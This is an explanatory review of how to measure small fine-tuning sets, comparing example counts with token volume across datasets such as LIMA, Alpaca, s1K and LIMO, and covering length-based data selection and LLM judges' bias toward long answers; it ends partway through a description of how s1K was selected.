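# Token volume and example count in small fine-tuning sets for instructions and reasoning

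## What is being counted when a fine-tuning set is called small?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text across an enormous body of documents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they then train the pretrained model on a far smaller set of prompts, each with a response worth imitating. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that about a thousand such examples can turn a pretrained model into a good assistant, or make it much better at competition mathematics. Many researchers read these results as evidence that the ability was already in the model, because a thousand examples seem too few to have taught it.

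However, a thousand examples can contain a lot of text. Responses in recent reasoning sets often run to thousands of words, so a set with far fewer examples than another can still contain more text. Whether a set is small therefore depends on whether we count examples or text. It is less obvious whether the gains from fine-tuning depend on the number of examples, the length of each one, the total amount of text, or some other property that long responses tend to have.

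### Tokens, loss and epochs

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Each model comes with a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and different tokenizers give different counts for the same text. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the size of one fine-tuning mixture as 40.8 billion tokens with the main tokenizer and 44.9 billion with the 0.9-billion-parameter model's tokenizer. A difference of a tenth between token counts from different papers may therefore be due entirely to the tokenizers.

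In SFT the model learns to predict each token of the response from everything before it. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write out the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to lower:

loss = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, and mⱼ is 1 for a response token and 0 for a prompt token. A response token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Prompt tokens supply context but add nothing to the loss. A 5,000-token response therefore contributes 100 times as many terms to the sum as a 50-token response, although each counts as one example.

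*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same masking for s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with responses. Each response consists of a reasoning trace, which is the written-out thinking that precedes a model's final answer, followed by a solution. The loss covers both parts but not the question. Training ran for five epochs, or full passes through the set, in batches of 16 examples, for a total of 315 parameter updates. Each update used roughly 75,000 tokens, whereas an update on 16 short chatbot replies might use a thousand.

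Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote the responses in s1K, and the researchers trained a weaker model, the openly available Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to reproduce them. Researchers call this distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes SFT on a teacher's traces as common practice for building smaller reasoning models. The length of a trace depends on which teacher wrote it, so a researcher who switches to a teacher with longer traces changes both the source of the traces and their length.

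### Why a thousand examples suggested that the ability was already there

The argument for small fine-tuning sets goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa on exactly 1,000 curated examples to make a model of the same name. Most of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the responses themselves. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems, and rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 58% against Google's Bard. LIMA also beat the same LLaMa fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples.

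Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They reasoned that if fine-tuning mostly teaches style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

The inference from the experiment reverses that corollary. The gain was large, but a set that small cannot have taught the ability, so pretraining must have. On this view, fine-tuning is elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Muennighoff and colleagues reason this way about mathematics, suggesting that the ability to reason is "already present in our model" and that their thousand examples merely activate it. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case with 800 examples.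 They propose that the threshold for eliciting complex reasoning depends on how complete the model's pretrained knowledge is and how well the examples demonstrate the process of solving a problem.

The claim that a fine-tuning set is small is a weak point, and nearly everyone supports it by counting examples. Zhou and colleagues describe Alpaca as "52 times more data" than LIMA. The model card for the first version of the LIMO reasoning set, GAIR's *LIMO*, compares 817 training samples with more than 100,000 for earlier work. Dataset names often include the number too, as in Alpaca-52k, Bespoke-Stratos-17k and OpenThoughts-114K. Example counts have remained the usual measure since long reasoning traces arrived. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the OpenThoughts3 set as 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026)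 notes that reasoning traces can span thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens, yet its headline comparison is between 5,000 examples and 89,000.

Fine-tuning sets with the same number of examples can produce different results. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports fine-tuning on 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as the grade-school word problems of GSM8k. The task-specific models were far better at their tasks. The paper treats the two sets as a similar data "budget" because they have the same number of examples, but their token counts may differ, since a GSM8k solution is typically a few lines of arithmetic and a LIMA response can be a whole article.

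### Four quantities

Let N be the number of distinct examples in a set, and L the mean length of a response in tokens. The set's token volume is then

T = N × L

Multiplying T by the number of epochs gives processed tokens, which count a response again each time the model trains on it.

LIMA lists the size and mean response length of each of its six sources. Weighting each length by the number of examples gives L ≈ 685 and T ≈ 685,000. (With prompts included, the paper puts the total at roughly 750,000.) Response lengths vary widely between sources. The 200 wikiHow articles average 1,811 tokens, so a fifth of the examples supplies more than half of the response tokens, and therefore more than half of the terms in a loss that sums over them.

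Wang and colleagues report 52,002 examples for Alpaca with a mean completion length of 64.6, or about 3.4 million completion tokens in total. Their table doesn't give the unit of length, but 64.6 is consistent with tokens. If the unit were words, the total would be closer to 4.5 million tokens.

Alpaca has 52 times as many examples as LIMA but only about five times as many tokens. The gap may disappear if we count the tokens processed during training. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs but selected a version of the model from between the fifth and the tenth, when it had processed between 3.4 and 6.9 million response tokens, the equivalent of one or two passes through Alpaca. It is still striking that LIMA won with a fifth of the distinct text, but better writing is a much more plausible explanation if the gap is fivefold rather than 52-fold.

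### The sets side by side

The table below does the same for the sets that matter most in what follows. The project repository for LIMO, GAIR's *LIMO* (2025), records two versions of the set, an original with 817 examples and a July 2025 replacement with 800. *LIMOPro* (2025), a study of how to prune reasoning traces, counts the tokens in both. The table also includes a current large open set, Dolci Think SFT, which has 2,268,468 examples and is described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), on a later model in the same family, puts Olmo 3's fine-tuning on reasoning data at 45.4 billion tokens, including prompts. If that figure counts two epochs, as the later model's own run had, the set itself has half as many tokens. The table therefore gives a range.

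| Set | Examples (N) | Mean length (L) | Token volume (T) | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 685 | 0.69 million | Zhou and colleagues |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 65 | 3.4 million | Wang and colleagues |
| s1K | 1,000 | 4,700 | 4.7 million | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 6,300 | 5.1 million | *LIMOPro* |
| LIMO, second version | 800 | 11,100 | 8.9 million | *LIMOPro* |
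| Pool behind s1K | 59,029 | 3,600 (thinking only) | 212 million | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Dolci Think SFT | 2,268,468 | 10,000–20,000 | 23–45 billion | *Olmo 3*; *Olmo Hybrid* |
| Jais 3 mixture | 22.2 million | 1,800 | 40.8 billion | *Jais 3* |

Ranking the sets by examples gives a different order from ranking them by tokens. Alpaca has 65 times as many examples as the second version of LIMO but well under half as many tokens. LIMA and s1K, both known as thousand-example sets, differ sevenfold in token volume. Alpaca has nearly the same number of examples as the pool from which Muennighoff and colleagues selected s1K, but the pool holds more than 60 times as much text. Among the largest sets, in the last two rows of the table, the Jais 3 mixture has about ten times as many examples as Dolci Think SFT but a token volume of the same order of magnitude.

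Counted in tokens, s1K looks large beside the instruction sets of 2023 but still tiny beside the reasoning sets of 2025 and 2026. It is 59 times smaller than its own pool in examples and about 45 times smaller in tokens, so the choice of unit makes little difference in that comparison. Dolci Think SFT has about 2,300 times as many examples as s1K and between 4,800 and 9,700 times as many tokens. The gap is wider in tokens because Dolci's responses are longer.

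Training for multiple epochs widens some of these gaps. Five epochs on s1K come to about 24 million processed tokens. Ye and colleagues trained for 15 epochs on the second version of LIMO, which has fewer examples than s1K, but this comes to about 133 million tokens, more than five times as many. That total is also more than 60% of the number of thinking tokens in s1's entire pool.

None of these totals is exact. For the same thousand examples of s1K, Muennighoff and colleagues give 4.7 million tokens, *LIMOPro* gives 4.5 million, and the mean of 5,058 tokens per example in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* implies 5.1 million. The count depends on the tokenizer and on what is included (the question, the trace, the final answer, formatting marks). The large differences in the table hold despite this variation. *LIMOPro* counts s1K and the first version of LIMO by one method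 and finds a difference between them, but that difference is too small to trust when the counts come from different papers.

### The three test sets

Researchers need a score to compare training sets. For chat, they often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two responses is better. These judgments can be misleading: in the comparison from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, GPT-4o picked the model trained on LIMA examples more often than the task-specific model, even though the LIMA-trained model got many GSM8k problems wrong. Work on reasoning therefore relies mostly on questions with checkable answers.

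Three test sets come up repeatedly. AIME24 is the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.

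AIME24 is the most cited of the three and also the noisiest. It has 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 percentage points. A model with a 50% chance of solving a typical problem has a standard error of about nine points on a single run, so a gap of one or two problems between training sets is weak evidence that one set is better. On MATH500 each problem counts for only 0.2 points, but most of the models at issue already score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

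Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Muennighoff and colleagues list Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for both s1 and LIMO, at 26.7% on AIME24, while Ye and colleagues list it at 16.5%. Ye and colleagues average over four sampled attempts at each problem, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues by default score one attempt without random sampling. Whether or not this difference accounts for the gap, ten points is as large as many of the effects that people want to explain, so comparisons within one paper are much safer.

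Muennighoff and colleagues list OpenAI's o3-mini at 83.8% on AIME24 in early 2025, against 50.0% for s1 without extra help at test time. Frontier models have since far surpassed all of these scores, so they are useful here only for comparing one training set with another.

### Three explanations that often run together

A set of long responses might produce a better model than a set of short ones for at least three reasons.

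One measure of a fine-tuning set's size is its volume, the total number of response tokens. The model learns a little from each token, so a set with more tokens teaches it more. If only volume matters, 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens should work as well as 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, since both total five million tokens.

Length itself may also matter. A model may need to train on long, unbroken pieces of work to learn to sustain a line of reasoning, notice an error some way back, or stop at the right moment. If so, the 1,000 long examples should give better results than the 5,000 short ones with the same total number of tokens.

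Length may instead be only a proxy for what causes the gain. Long traces often come from stronger teachers, hard problems take longer to solve, and checking one's work adds words. Teacher strength, problem difficulty or checking could each cause the gain. If so, making responses longer should stop helping once the teacher, the difficulty and the style are held fixed.

Published comparisons seldom separate the effects of token volume, example length and teacher. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced every trace in s1K with one from a different teacher, DeepSeek's R1, and called the result s1K-1.1. The questions and the number of examples stayed the same. Mean length rose from 5,058 to 10,038 tokens by the count in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, so total volume also roughly doubled. The AIME24 score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two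 problems. The greater volume, the longer examples or the new teacher could each explain that gain.

An older result implies that neither token volume nor example length can fully explain a model's performance, at least for chat. In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange and, separately, on 2,000 from wikiHow. If lengths matched those in LIMA, the wikiHow set had more than three times as many tokens. Yet ChatGPT graded the Stack Exchange model clearly higher for helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues credit the greater variety of the Stack Exchange prompts, since every wikiHow prompt asks how to do something, but they concede that other differences between the two sites may have contributed. The experiment doesn't show how much volume and length each contribute when prompts are equally varied, or whether the same is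 true for mathematics.

The three explanations can also each be partly true, and a single experiment can only partly separate them. Because T = N × L, changing one of these quantities changes at least one of the others. If a researcher keeps N at 1,000 and picks longer responses, the token volume also rises, so a gain could come from either. If the researcher instead fixes the token volume and picks longer responses, the set must have fewer examples, which removes some of the variety that seems to have helped Stack Exchange.

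## Do the longest responses make the best instruction-tuning set?

One way to test whether length matters is to train on only the examples with the longest responses in an existing fine-tuning set. A small enough selection has fewer examples and fewer tokens than the full set, so if it produces a better model, more data can't be the reason. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Long Is More for Alignment*, keeping the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from each of two datasets. The first was Alpaca, whose responses came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The second was Evol-Instruct-70k, also called WizardLM, for which ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's instructions step by step into harder ones and answered them.

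The main automatic alternative at the time was to ask a language model which examples were good. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. According to GPT-4, LLaMA models fine-tuned on this subset beat models fine-tuned on all of Alpaca or on a random subset of the same size. Three people voted on responses to 160 prompts, preferring the AlpaGasus model on 63 and the full-Alpaca model on 33, with 64 ties. More examples still helped after filtering, as random draws of 3,000 and 6,000 from the filtered set did worse than all 9,229.

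For the AlpaGasus comparison, Zhao and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from each pool, to match LIMA's size. Selecting by score and selecting by length produce almost entirely different sets. Most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses had scored 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them.

### Results on three base models

GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 1,030 instructions from five test sets, seeing each pair in both orders because LLM judges tend to favour one position. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses beat the same model fine-tuned on all of Alpaca, on its 1,000 top-scored examples, or on LIMA. It won 46.3% of comparisons against the LIMA version and lost 28.3%, although LIMA was carefully curated and the Alpaca examples were simply sorted by length. Google's PaLM-2, used as a second judge, gave the same ranking.

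Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Small models have low win rates on this benchmark.

| Fine-tuning set | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca (52,002) | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| Top-scored 1,000 (AlpaGasus) | 2.69 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| LIMA (1,000) | 2.74 | 6.76 | 5.64 |
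| Longest 1,000 | 3.16 | 7.13 | 4.80 |
| Longest 1,000, rewritten | 6.00 | 11.74 | 8.44 |

Training on the 1,000 longest responses from Alpaca beat training on the full dataset for every base model. The other comparisons are less clear. On Llama-2-7B, the longest responses led LIMA by 0.42 points, but the standard error of a win rate near 3% on 805 instructions could be as high as 0.6 points. On Llama-2-13B, they lost to LIMA by 0.84 points and matched the top-scored examples.

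The results were also closer on Evol-Instruct. The longest 1,000 examples scored 4.09 there, against 3.44 for the full 70,000, but the top-scored 1,000 reached 4.32 with noticeably shorter answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that good examples are easier to find with a quality filter in Evol-Instruct because its data is better to begin with.

The training sets rank differently again on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. With Mistral-7B, LIMA (6.18) and the top-scored examples (6.06) both beat the longest 1,000 examples (5.80). With Llama-2-13B, full Alpaca narrowly beat the longest 1,000. The full set also won with OpenHermes-2.5, a better and much larger pool of about a million examples from many sources. Mistral-7B scored 7.22 after training on all of it and 6.83 after training on its longest 1,000 examples.

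### Volume and length as explanations

Zhao and colleagues report that LIMA's responses are, on average, more than twice as long as Alpaca's 1,000 longest. LIMA's responses average about 685 tokens, so the 1,000 selected from Alpaca must average less than about 340, or under 0.34 million tokens in total. Full Alpaca has about 3.4 million, so the winning set had at most a tenth of the distinct text.

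Even with more repetition, training on the small sets processed fewer tokens than training on full Alpaca. The small sets ran for 15 epochs, or at most 5.1 million tokens, while full Alpaca ran for three, or roughly 10 million. The longest 1,000 examples still gave better results, despite also containing fewer distinct tokens, so volume did not cause that gain.

The MT-Bench scores show the same pattern. Llama-2-7B scored 3.74 both after training on all of Alpaca and after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, which would contain only about 65,000 response tokens, a fiftieth of the full set's volume. It scored 3.96 after training on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses, but 0.22 points is a small difference on 80 questions.

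These runs differed in more than the data, however. Zhao and colleagues cut examples off at 512 tokens when training on the full sets and at 2,048 when training on the small ones, and they also used different learning rates. The shorter limit probably mattered little for Alpaca, where few responses are that long. It could matter a great deal for Evol-Instruct, where the longest 1,000 responses average more than twice LIMA's length, because training on the full set left out the ends of such responses.

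Comparing sets of 1,000 examples avoids the problem of unequal size. With PaLM-2 as judge, a model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses won 72.1% of comparisons against one trained on a random 1,000, and lost 9.9%. The win and loss rates were 84.3% and 5.3% on OpenHermes, but 39.7% and 31.2% on Evol-Instruct. The OpenHermes result weakens the argument that length helps only when the pool is poor. But when the number of examples is fixed, longer responses also mean more tokens, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of length from that of token volume.

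Length on its own doesn't explain the results either. LIMA has the same number of examples as the Alpaca selection, with more than twice the mean length and more than twice the volume, but Llama-2-7B still did worse when fine-tuned on LIMA. The two sets have different writers and prompts, which evidently outweighed the difference in length.

The rewritten set in the last row of the table is the best evidence for a third factor. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses, asked what was wrong with it, and had the model write a better version with the same content. The rewriting prompt suggested adjusting the level of detail or adding bullet points. On Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose from 3.16 to 6.00, a far larger gain than from selecting by length, and the fine-tuned model's answers became slightly shorter. The training prompts and the number of examples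 stayed the same. The rewriting used a stronger teacher and also changed the structure of the responses, so it isn't clear which helped, but the quality of the writing seems to matter more than its length.

### Do LLM judges simply prefer long answers?

A model trained on long responses writes long answers, and LLM judges tend to rate long answers higher. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by prompting GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed. The model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. That 41-point difference, from a one-line change to the prompt, is about a hundred times the difference between LIMA and the longest 1,000 on Llama-2-7B.

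People also prefer longer answers. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for training models on human or simulated preferences, reports that choosing the best of 16 answers roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. A longer answer may be more useful, so a judge who prefers it isn't necessarily wrong.

Zhao and colleagues ran several checks, some stronger than others. In the head-to-head comparisons, the LIMA model and the model trained on the 1,000 longest responses wrote answers of similar length. Length bias is therefore unlikely to explain the win over LIMA, but it could still explain the wins over the models trained on full Alpaca and AlpaGasus, which wrote much shorter answers.

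Zhao and colleagues prevented those two models from producing the token that ends an answer until they had generated at least 150 tokens. This made their answers about as long as those of the longest-1,000 model, but both judges still preferred the longest-1,000 model's answers. A model forced to continue after it has finished will often pad or repeat itself, so the test shows only that padding doesn't make the judges prefer an answer. They may still favor longer answers that aren't padded.

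Prompting for a particular length is fairer, because the model can adapt its whole answer to that length. None of the prompts worked on Llama-2-7B, so Zhao and colleagues used Mistral-7B. They prompted the full-Alpaca model for a set number of paragraphs, and its answers averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the longest-1,000 model. They also prompted the longest-1,000 model to use as few words as possible, which brought its average to 158 tokens, and compared it with a prompted AlpaGasus model that averaged 143. The longest-1,000 model won both comparisons with both judges. This is the strongest of the automatic controls, although it covers only one base model and omits LIMA.

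Another check raised the limit on answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The longest-1,000 model's average answer length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,810 to 2,290, and its win rate fell from 3.16 to 3.11. This check is not very informative, because only answers that had reached the old limit could get longer, and an answer of more than 2,000 tokens has probably gone wrong.

Human evaluators agreed with the LLM judges on the one comparison they made. They gave 425 preferences on answers to 100 instructions, and the model trained on the longest 1,000 Alpaca examples had a 71.0% win rate against the model trained on all of Alpaca. They were told to ignore length, but people may not manage to do that. The full-Alpaca model was also one of the weakest in the study, so we don't know whether people would prefer the model trained on the longest 1,000 examples to one trained on LIMA.

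Zhao and colleagues also compared the models on factual benchmarks, which need no judge. They averaged scores on mostly multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, leaving out HellaSwag because it shared wikiHow articles with LIMA. Llama-2-7B scored 53.1% before fine-tuning. Training on either the longest 1,000 or the top-scored 1,000 examples added about a point, while LIMA raised the score to 55.9% and the rewritten set raised it to 56.4%. LIMA therefore beat the longest 1,000 on these tests, even though GPT-4 had preferred the longest-1,000 model's answers in the head-to-head comparison on the same base model.

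### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction for the bias. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The model term measures the model's overall quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is φ · tanh(d / s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice for that model. The tanh function levels off, so adding words to an answer that is already much longer has little further effect. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero.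 It estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

The correction narrows the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed versions from 41 points to about 10, with scores of 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The AlpacaEval scores in the table above are not corrected for answer length, and the correction would probably change the order on Llama-2-7B. Among weak models on the leaderboard of Dubois and colleagues, the correction lowers Guanaco-13B (average answer length 1,774) from 3.5 to 3.0 and raises Falcon-7B-Instruct (478) from 2.1 to 4.0. It also raises the original Alpaca-7B, whose answers are short, from 2.6 to 5.9. The longest-1,000 model's answers average 1,810 and the full-Alpaca model's average 586. If the correction affects them similarly, the longest-1,000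 model would lose its lead of 3.16 to 2.74 and fall behind. Its lead over LIMA might also disappear, because LIMA's answers average 1,360 and the correction hardly changes the score of Guanaco-7B, whose answers average 1,364. The increase from 3.16 to 6.00 after rewriting should remain, because the two models' answers are about equally long.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 5,000 examples from Evol-Instruct, chosen either for having the longest responses or for being dissimilar from one another. The model trained on the longest responses had a higher raw win rate, 5.86 to 4.91, but a lower length-controlled win rate, 7.04 to 9.55.

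The corrected figures also have problems. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs some answers from each model that are longer than the baseline's and some that are shorter. If a model's answers are nearly always longer, or nearly always shorter, the estimate is an extrapolation, and this may well be true of a model trained on full Alpaca. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that developers can still move a single model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by changing its target length. The correction also assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, so it removes some real quality along with the bias when extra detail helps the reader.

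### Later tests of length as a selection rule

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the same rule of choosing the longest responses on Llama-2-7B, with identical training settings for every set. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses won 45 percentage points more often than it lost to the model trained on all of Alpaca. It also beat models trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, for quality, or for diversity. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, the margin over the full set was 14 points.

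On WizardLM, however, Shen's model trained on the longest 1,000 examples did worse than the one trained on the full set. Shen needed the longest 6%, or about 4,200 examples, to beat the full set. Zhao and colleagues had found that 1,000 were enough with the same pool and base model. The results may differ because of the 512-token limit on Zhao and colleagues' full-set run or the 15 epochs they used for the small sets.

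Shen thinks the longest responses work well because fine-tuning teaches style and people regard detailed answers as more helpful. To check this, he read GPT-4's reasons in 50 comparisons that the longest-1,000 model had won. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, a choice Shen agreed with. In four others, GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed. He also told GPT-4 to disregard length, and 94% of its verdicts stayed the same. That could mean that the judge wasn't biased toward length, or that the instruction had no effect.

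Benchmarks with checkable answers provide some independent evidence for choosing the longest responses, at least over the full Alpaca set. On seven tasks that don't need long answers, Shen found average scores of 49.9% for the longest 1,000, 47.9% for a random 1,000 and 46.2% for the full set. *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap with the newer Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning on the longest 5% of Alpaca gave an average of 57.8% over seven benchmarks, against 47.4% for the whole set. The longest 5% also beat the whole set for both WizardLM and Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, but on those two a rule that picks examples by difficulty did as well or slightly better.

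Part of this gain may come from the longest responses harming the base model less than the full set does. In Shen's experiment, the base model scored 47.4% before fine-tuning, so training on all of Alpaca made it worse. Jia and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B scored 20.0% on the GSM8k word problems after training on all of Alpaca and 56.5% after training on the longest 5%. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports 55.1% for the same base model before fine-tuning. The two studies may have run the test differently, but the figures suggest that training on the long responses mostly preserved an ability that training on the full set of short, often faulty ones had suppressed. Jia and colleagues did not test a random 5%, so training on fewer examples of any length might have preserved much of that ability too.

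Selection rules that work on Alpaca often fail on bigger and more varied pools. Xia and colleagues used six published or simple scoring methods to select 10,000 examples from OpenHermes-2.5 and from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. None of the methods did significantly better than random selection. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that, with pools of almost six million examples, many methods did worse than random selection and got worse as the pool grew.

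Selecting by length held up better than most selection methods when Xia and colleagues adjusted it to keep the mix of topics. They grouped similar examples into clusters and chose by length within each cluster. Llama-3-8B averaged 56.2% after training on the OpenHermes selection, above all five random selections (51.6% to 54.0%) but below the full set (57.2%). On WildChat, the length-based selection beat the full set, 55.5% to 54.6%. Qwen2-7B, a stronger base model, did not benefit, as its scores of 58.2% and 58.6% fell within the range of the random selections. Xia and colleagues conclude that long text helps weaker base models most. Two base models are weak evidence for that, but the Qwen2-7B results show that the effect isn't general.

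The worst result for choosing the longest responses comes from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain keyword at least three times. The program gives no credit for the rich answers that an LLM judge rewards. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on subsets of Alpaca and counted the prompts for which the model followed every instruction. The model scored 36.2% when trained on the full set and only 19.4% when trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. Every other selection method also scored below 27% with 1,000 examples, so the small number of examples was part of the problem. Using 5,000 examples instead added less than three points when choosing the longest responses, but nine when choosing the longest instructions.

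### What long responses bring with them

Shen found that four verbs (write, generate, create and compose) account for 70% of the instructions behind Alpaca's longest 1,000 responses. Selecting by length therefore turns a general set into one made up mostly of writing tasks. Training on these should help a model with open-ended requests but do little to help it follow precise formatting rules, which may help explain the IFEval result. The longest 1,000 examples also differ from a random 1,000 in their prompts, not only in their responses.

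Other results suggest that this narrowing hurts performance. Xia and colleagues tried ranking examples by the total loss on the response, which favours long responses to simple instructions. Llama-3-8B scored 47.6% when trained on OpenHermes examples chosen this way, lower than with any random selection. Applying the same ranking within clusters raised the score to 52.5%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect. Their MT-Bench scores rose by 0.13 to 0.14 points when they picked OpenHermes's longest responses in proportion to its original sources. Selecting by length within clusters also gave Llama-3-8B a better IFEval score than any random selection from OpenHermes, so long responses don't have to harm instruction-following if the prompts stay varied.

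Long responses may also contain more to learn. Yang and colleagues examined this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. Across Alpaca, the number of active features rose almost in step with text length (r = 0.92), which they take as support for this idea. But more text will activate more features almost whatever it contains, so the correlation doesn't show that long responses are richer per token. With 1,000 examples, selecting for new features gave 26.8% on IFEval, against 19.4% for selecting by length, which suggests that variety is the more useful target.

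Methods that select examples by activity inside the model can unintentionally favor length. *MADS* (2026), which chooses instructions by the neurons they activate, reports that longer instructions were more likely to be selected even after controlling for the complexity of the activity. As a control, it used a random set with the same distribution of instruction lengths. A random set matched on response length would be just as useful for the methods above, but few studies include one.

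Some tokens in a response don't teach the model to follow instructions. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) compared how probable each response token was with and without the instruction. In Alpaca-GPT4, the instruction made almost no difference for 22% of tokens when measured with GPT-2 and for about 28% when measured with Llama-3.1-8B. For example, "Einstein" is easy to predict after "Albert" in an answer about a famous scientist, whatever the question was. Two sets with the same token volume can therefore differ considerably in how many of their tokens teach instruction following.

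In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (October 2026), Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano sorted the examples in two large instruction sets, Natural Instructions and FLAN, by one property at a time. To hold the amount of text fixed, they divided each sorted list into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, prompts included. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on each part and measured how well the models predicted the correct answers to held-out examples. The ratio of response length to prompt length was the best guide to how useful a part would be, while the total length of an example was a poor one. The examples with the highest ratios were seldom the longest, and in FLAN 85.5% of them fell in the part with the shortest examples.

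Necula and colleagues checked whether the ratio was just a proxy for how closely a response matched its prompt in meaning. When they removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and divided the data by closeness in meaning, a different part did best than before. Removing the examples closest in meaning barely affected the results for the ratio. This evidence is limited because each run used a single random seed and the scores from an LLM judge overlapped too much to separate the parts clearly.

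They see their result as support for Zhao and colleagues, but the responses they compare are far shorter. In FLAN, the median answer was 24.5 tokens in the high-ratio part and 3 tokens in the other two, so the contrast is mostly between a sentence or two and a label such as "positive". Equal total tokens also don't mean equal response tokens. Going by the medians, responses make up about a third of the text in FLAN's high-ratio part and less than 3% in the others. The high-ratio part therefore had perhaps ten times as many response tokens, which could explain its advantage just as well as response length could.

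## What do s1 and LIMO show about the length of traces?

Competition mathematics has checkable answers, so LLM judges' preference for long responses can't distort the results. The training examples are also much longer than chat examples. Responses in s1K average about 4,700 tokens, at least 13 times the average for Alpaca's 1,000 longest.

Length was one criterion for choosing the examples in both s1K and LIMO, although researchers usually cite these datasets for how few examples they contain. The two papers also report experiments that vary the number of examples, the length of the traces or the total number of tokens. These experiments are more informative about length than the headline scores.

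### How the s1 researchers chose 1,000 examples

Muennighoff and colleagues narrowed their pool of 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and each with a response from Gemini, by quality, difficulty and diversity.

The quality filter removed questions for which the Gemini service had returned an error and questions with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581 questions. The filter did not require Gemini's answer to be correct, and an automatic grader later judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K to be right.

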